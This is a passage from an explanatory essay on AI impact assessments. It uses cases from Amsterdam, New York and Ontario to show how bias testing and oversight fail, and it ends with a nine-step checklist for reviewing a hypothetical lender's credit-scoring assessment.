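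Amsterdam offers a closer parallel to the lender. A 2025 joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw describes Smart Check, a model the city built to pick out welfare applications to investigate. Tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged too many non-Dutch applicants, so the developers reweighted the training data. The new version passed the city's bias tests, but in a trial on real applications it was biased against Dutch applicants and women, and the city dropped the project. Without the trial, the city would have launched the model. The lender's plan to rescore past applications could miss bias in the same way, which is a good reason to repeat the measurement in the first months of live use.

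*Null Compliance* shows why published results can mislead readers about whether a law works. Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The tools may really have treated groups that evenly. But an employer with a bad result could have stopped using the tool, which would mean the law worked, or decided that the law did not apply to it and posted nothing, which would mean the law failed. The posted audits would not include either employer. The four uses that Veterans Affairs withdrew or moved back to an earlier stage are similarly ambiguous. They may have been dangerous, or the agency may have decided they were not worth the paperwork.

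In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 university students played roles such as product manager and completed one of three existing forms, including Canada's and Microsoft's, for an imagined generative AI system. Comparing their answers before and after the exercise gave preliminary evidence that it changed how they saw the risks and who was responsible for them. However, the change may have come from discussing the system rather than from the form, and students, unlike product teams, have no launch date to meet. The paper also noted that few people had evaluated these forms. Canadian officials told Kaye that mixed teams write better assessments, which is plausible, but the officials run the process and so are not independent judges of it.

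Successes may also be harder to see than failures. When an assessment persuades a company not to buy a model, no applicant is harmed, no regulator investigates, and the company has little reason to publish what happened. The shortage of examples of success is therefore poor evidence either way about whether assessments work. Even a competent test can have no effect, as in FRA's recruitment example, where the organisation measured bias and then changed nothing.

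### How the work fails

The easiest way to fail is to decide that no duty applies. In 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited how state agencies govern their AI. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles was the only agency with its own AI oversight policy, and that it had exempted its facial recognition system, although state guidelines clearly count such systems as AI. According to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025), the Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, complained that state policy "leaves agencies free to determine" what responsible use is. City & State (2026) found that New York City likewise relies on its agencies to report their own tools. The remedy is to have someone who does not want to use the system write down why a rule doesn't cover it, and to keep those notes together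 so a reviewer can see whether the exclusions form a pattern.

Other tools escape assessment because nobody decided whether staff should use them. In five months of 2025, Ontario's civil servants visited 400 AI websites, 244 of which a security tool rated unsafe. The one generative AI tool the government had approved accounted for 6% of their generative AI use.

Assessments also come too late. The US deadline applied to systems already in use, so many agencies were assessing something their staff depended on. Before launch, the lender can reject its model and keep the ten officers who decide applications by hand. A year later those officers have left, and rejecting the model means hiring and training ten people while applications pile up. An assessor at that point will look for conditions that make the model tolerable and will hardly consider switching it off. Canada's rule on publishing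 before launch helps because it lets an outsider compare the publication date with the launch date.

Copying the vendor's text saves the most time, so it is probably the failure that most tempts a small deployer. Ontario's new identity check uses facial recognition to let people register for online services. The vendor's test report used a sample that was too small and did not represent the province's population, and the responsible ministry did not address the gap. The Auditor General warned that some groups might face more rejections or delays as a result. The lender could make the same mistake by relying on a vendor's report on 50,000 salaried borrowers, which would look far more impressive than its own test of 400 files.

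A measure can also stop working after a good assessment if nobody is responsible for it. Ontario planned to track AI projects after their endorsement but had not settled who would do it, how or when. Suppose the lender repairs its upload page in March, but a contractor redesigns the website in September and the new page rejects photographed payslips again. The assessment still lists the repair as complete, and call centre staff are the first to learn of the fault. If a named person were responsible for uploading a test photograph every month, they would catch the fault within weeks.

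### A test for the lender's file

A reviewer can apply the following test in a day or two. It relies mostly on logs, dates and conversations, because a well-written assessment can hide every failure described above.

1. Ask for last quarter's software payments and a list of the AI websites that staff visited, and look for each tool in the inventory. If one is missing, the lender has never considered which duties apply to it.
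2. Read the note that explains why the fraud filter falls outside the high-risk rules. It should give a reason, a date and the name of someone other than the filter's owner.
3. Put four dates in order: the vendor contract, the assessment, the approval and the first live score. The approval must come before the live score. If the contract came before the assessment, look for a clause that let the lender withdraw.
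4. Cross out every sentence in the assessment that would be just as true of another lender with the same model. What is left should deal with group B, irregular incomes and the upload page.
5. Pick two measures and ask who owns them. Each owner should be able to produce the latest result and explain what they did about the last bad one.
6. Draw 30 refusals at random from the files that officers should have reread, and look for the officers' notes. If they skip one file in ten, a sample of this size has about a 96% chance of including at least one skipped file.
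7. Recalculate a published figure from the logs, such as the 190 loans approved after 800 requests for a rereading.
8. Call the number in the public statement, as the Comptroller's staff did in New York, and see whether the call reaches somebody who can order a rereading.
9. Ask what the assessment changed. The answer could be a variable, a minimum score, a launch date or a purchase that the lender decided against. If nothing changed, either the model had no faults worth correcting, which is hard to believe when it was turning away 5,990 good borrowers a year, or nobody with the power to change it took any notice.
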